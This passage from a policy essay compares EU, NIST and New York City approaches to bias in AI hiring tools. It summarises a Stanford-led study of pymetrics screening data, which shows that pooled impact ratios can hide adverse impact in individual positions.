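The provider's discretion has limits. Article 10 requires it to look for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, regardless of its own specification, and the French and Dutch rulings against Facebook did not depend on the company's idea of fairness. I think providers should be free to choose the measure, but it is harder to defend letting them decide whether to disclose it or test outcomes. Regulators could require providers to publish the measure, the tolerance and the reasons without prescribing any of them.

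Davis and Schmidt also question the legitimacy of legislators' decision to leave difficult questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. In January 2025 the Commission published a draft decision that told those bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights. Experts can explain what the law forbids, but the law leaves open many choices about how much error to tolerate. The people affected by the errors have at least as good a claim as the experts to be heard on those choices.

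### Two American approaches

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In Map, an organisation first establishes the context by documenting what a system is for, where people will use it, which laws and norms apply there, and whom it could benefit or harm. The organisation should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead. Measure includes tests of fairness and bias, based on the concerns identified in Map.

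This order suits the problem, and the early decision about whether to proceed guards against the solutionism trap. The framework also recognises that people in charge of one stage of a system's life often cannot see or control the others. But it is voluntary, sets no tolerances, and does not specify whether the vendor or the employer must gather a particular fact. A vendor could complete Map by imagining a typical client, and a real client would have no duty to correct the vendor's assumptions.

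New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires much less judgement. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

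The hiring vendor's model has an impact ratio of 0.53 for group B at both the call centre and the warehouse. The auditor does not need to know who was qualified, as an audit of equal opportunity would require, and neither the employer nor the vendor can choose a more flattering measure. The results are also public, unlike the EU's proposed bias profile. But the ratio does not show that the call centre interviews the people the model selects, while the warehouse hires them without meeting them. The city also sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot formally pass or fail.

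Employers have found ways to avoid the audit as well. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, cite research which found that the law has had limited effect because employers use their own discretion to decide whether it covers them. Bommasani and colleagues also object to how the city handles data from several employers. Its guidance lets a vendor give an auditor records collected from many clients, and its worked example appears to merge them all. This can hide large disparities, as two imaginary jobs show:

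| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, tested whether this happens in practice. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The data covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

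For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, because employers received an average of 2,404 applications per position and could not read them all.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning sign. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

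The picture changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as US employment guidelines do. They counted adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. These are the results for Black applicants in the positions with enough data on race:

| Type of job | Positions tested | Share with adverse impact |
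|---|---|---|
| Management | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 16.7% |
| Sales | 64 | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 7.3% |
| All positions, including other and unclassified jobs | 772 | 10.6% |

Some of these positions attracted many applicants, so 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to a position with adverse impact against them. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

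The headline of Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, is slightly overstated. The favourable result came from the vendor's own analysis of pooled data, not from an audit under New York City's Local Law 144. But such an audit could miss the same disparities, because the city's method appears to pool data in the same way.

The study does not show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues did not know which applicants would have done the job well, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well. They expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Results may also differ for vendors that screen résumés.

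The disparities are more striking because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Outside researchers examined seven of the models and found that the company had trained them under constraints meant to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why this was not enough. One possible explanation is a distribution shift between the people the company tested a model on and those who applied for the job.

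The vendor's records also showed that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendations, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. A single employer's impact assessment could not detect this pattern, because it depends on the same applicants' results at other firms. The provider therefore has part of the deployment context too.

### Which approach informs the designer?

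The rules create several documents, but few of them carry facts about the setting to the person who designs the model:

| Document | Who produces it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (EU) | Provider | Deployer |
| Bias profile (draft EU standard) | Provider | Authorities |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU) | Some deployers | Market surveillance authority |
| Bias audit summary (New York City) | Independent auditor, for the employer | The public |

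The EU's approach comes closest to ensuring that someone supplies the context, because it gives a provider a legal reason to learn about the setting before selling a product. It would work best for a vendor that states a narrow purpose and has to support it with suitable data. NIST's framework describes a better process but is voluntary. An audit under Local Law 144 could show a designer that a disparity exists, if the auditor analyzes each job separately, but it would not explain the cause or the harm.

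None of these laws or standards requires an ordinary private employer to describe its workplace to the vendor while the vendor can still change the design. At pymetrics, employers influenced a model mainly by choosing which employees it learned from. A vendor cannot tell from a list of 50 employees how managers judged them, what happens to rejected applicants, or whether the job has changed since those people were hired.

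The EU already requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and it could require a similar one between the provider and deployers. Before the vendor fixed its fairness measure and tolerance, the call centre would have to state who reads the recommendations, how supervisors rate staff and which groups have complained of unfair treatment. The vendor would have to report results for each job once enough people had applied. A vendor with hundreds of clients could use a short standard form and investigate further where the answers differed from its assumptions.

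An employer might still hide unflattering facts, and liability could discourage that or encourage it. Dunham quotes Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the Stanford study and thinks the hiring firm, not the vendor, generally bears the legal risk. That risk gives employers a reason to demand figures for each position, but also to avoid putting known problems in writing. Vendors may soon face more pressure too. In a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, a federal judge has ruled that the company can be treated as an employer under anti-discrimination law because it performs screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. A vendor that shares the liability has more reason to ask how its clients will use the model, and to refuse a sale if they will not say.
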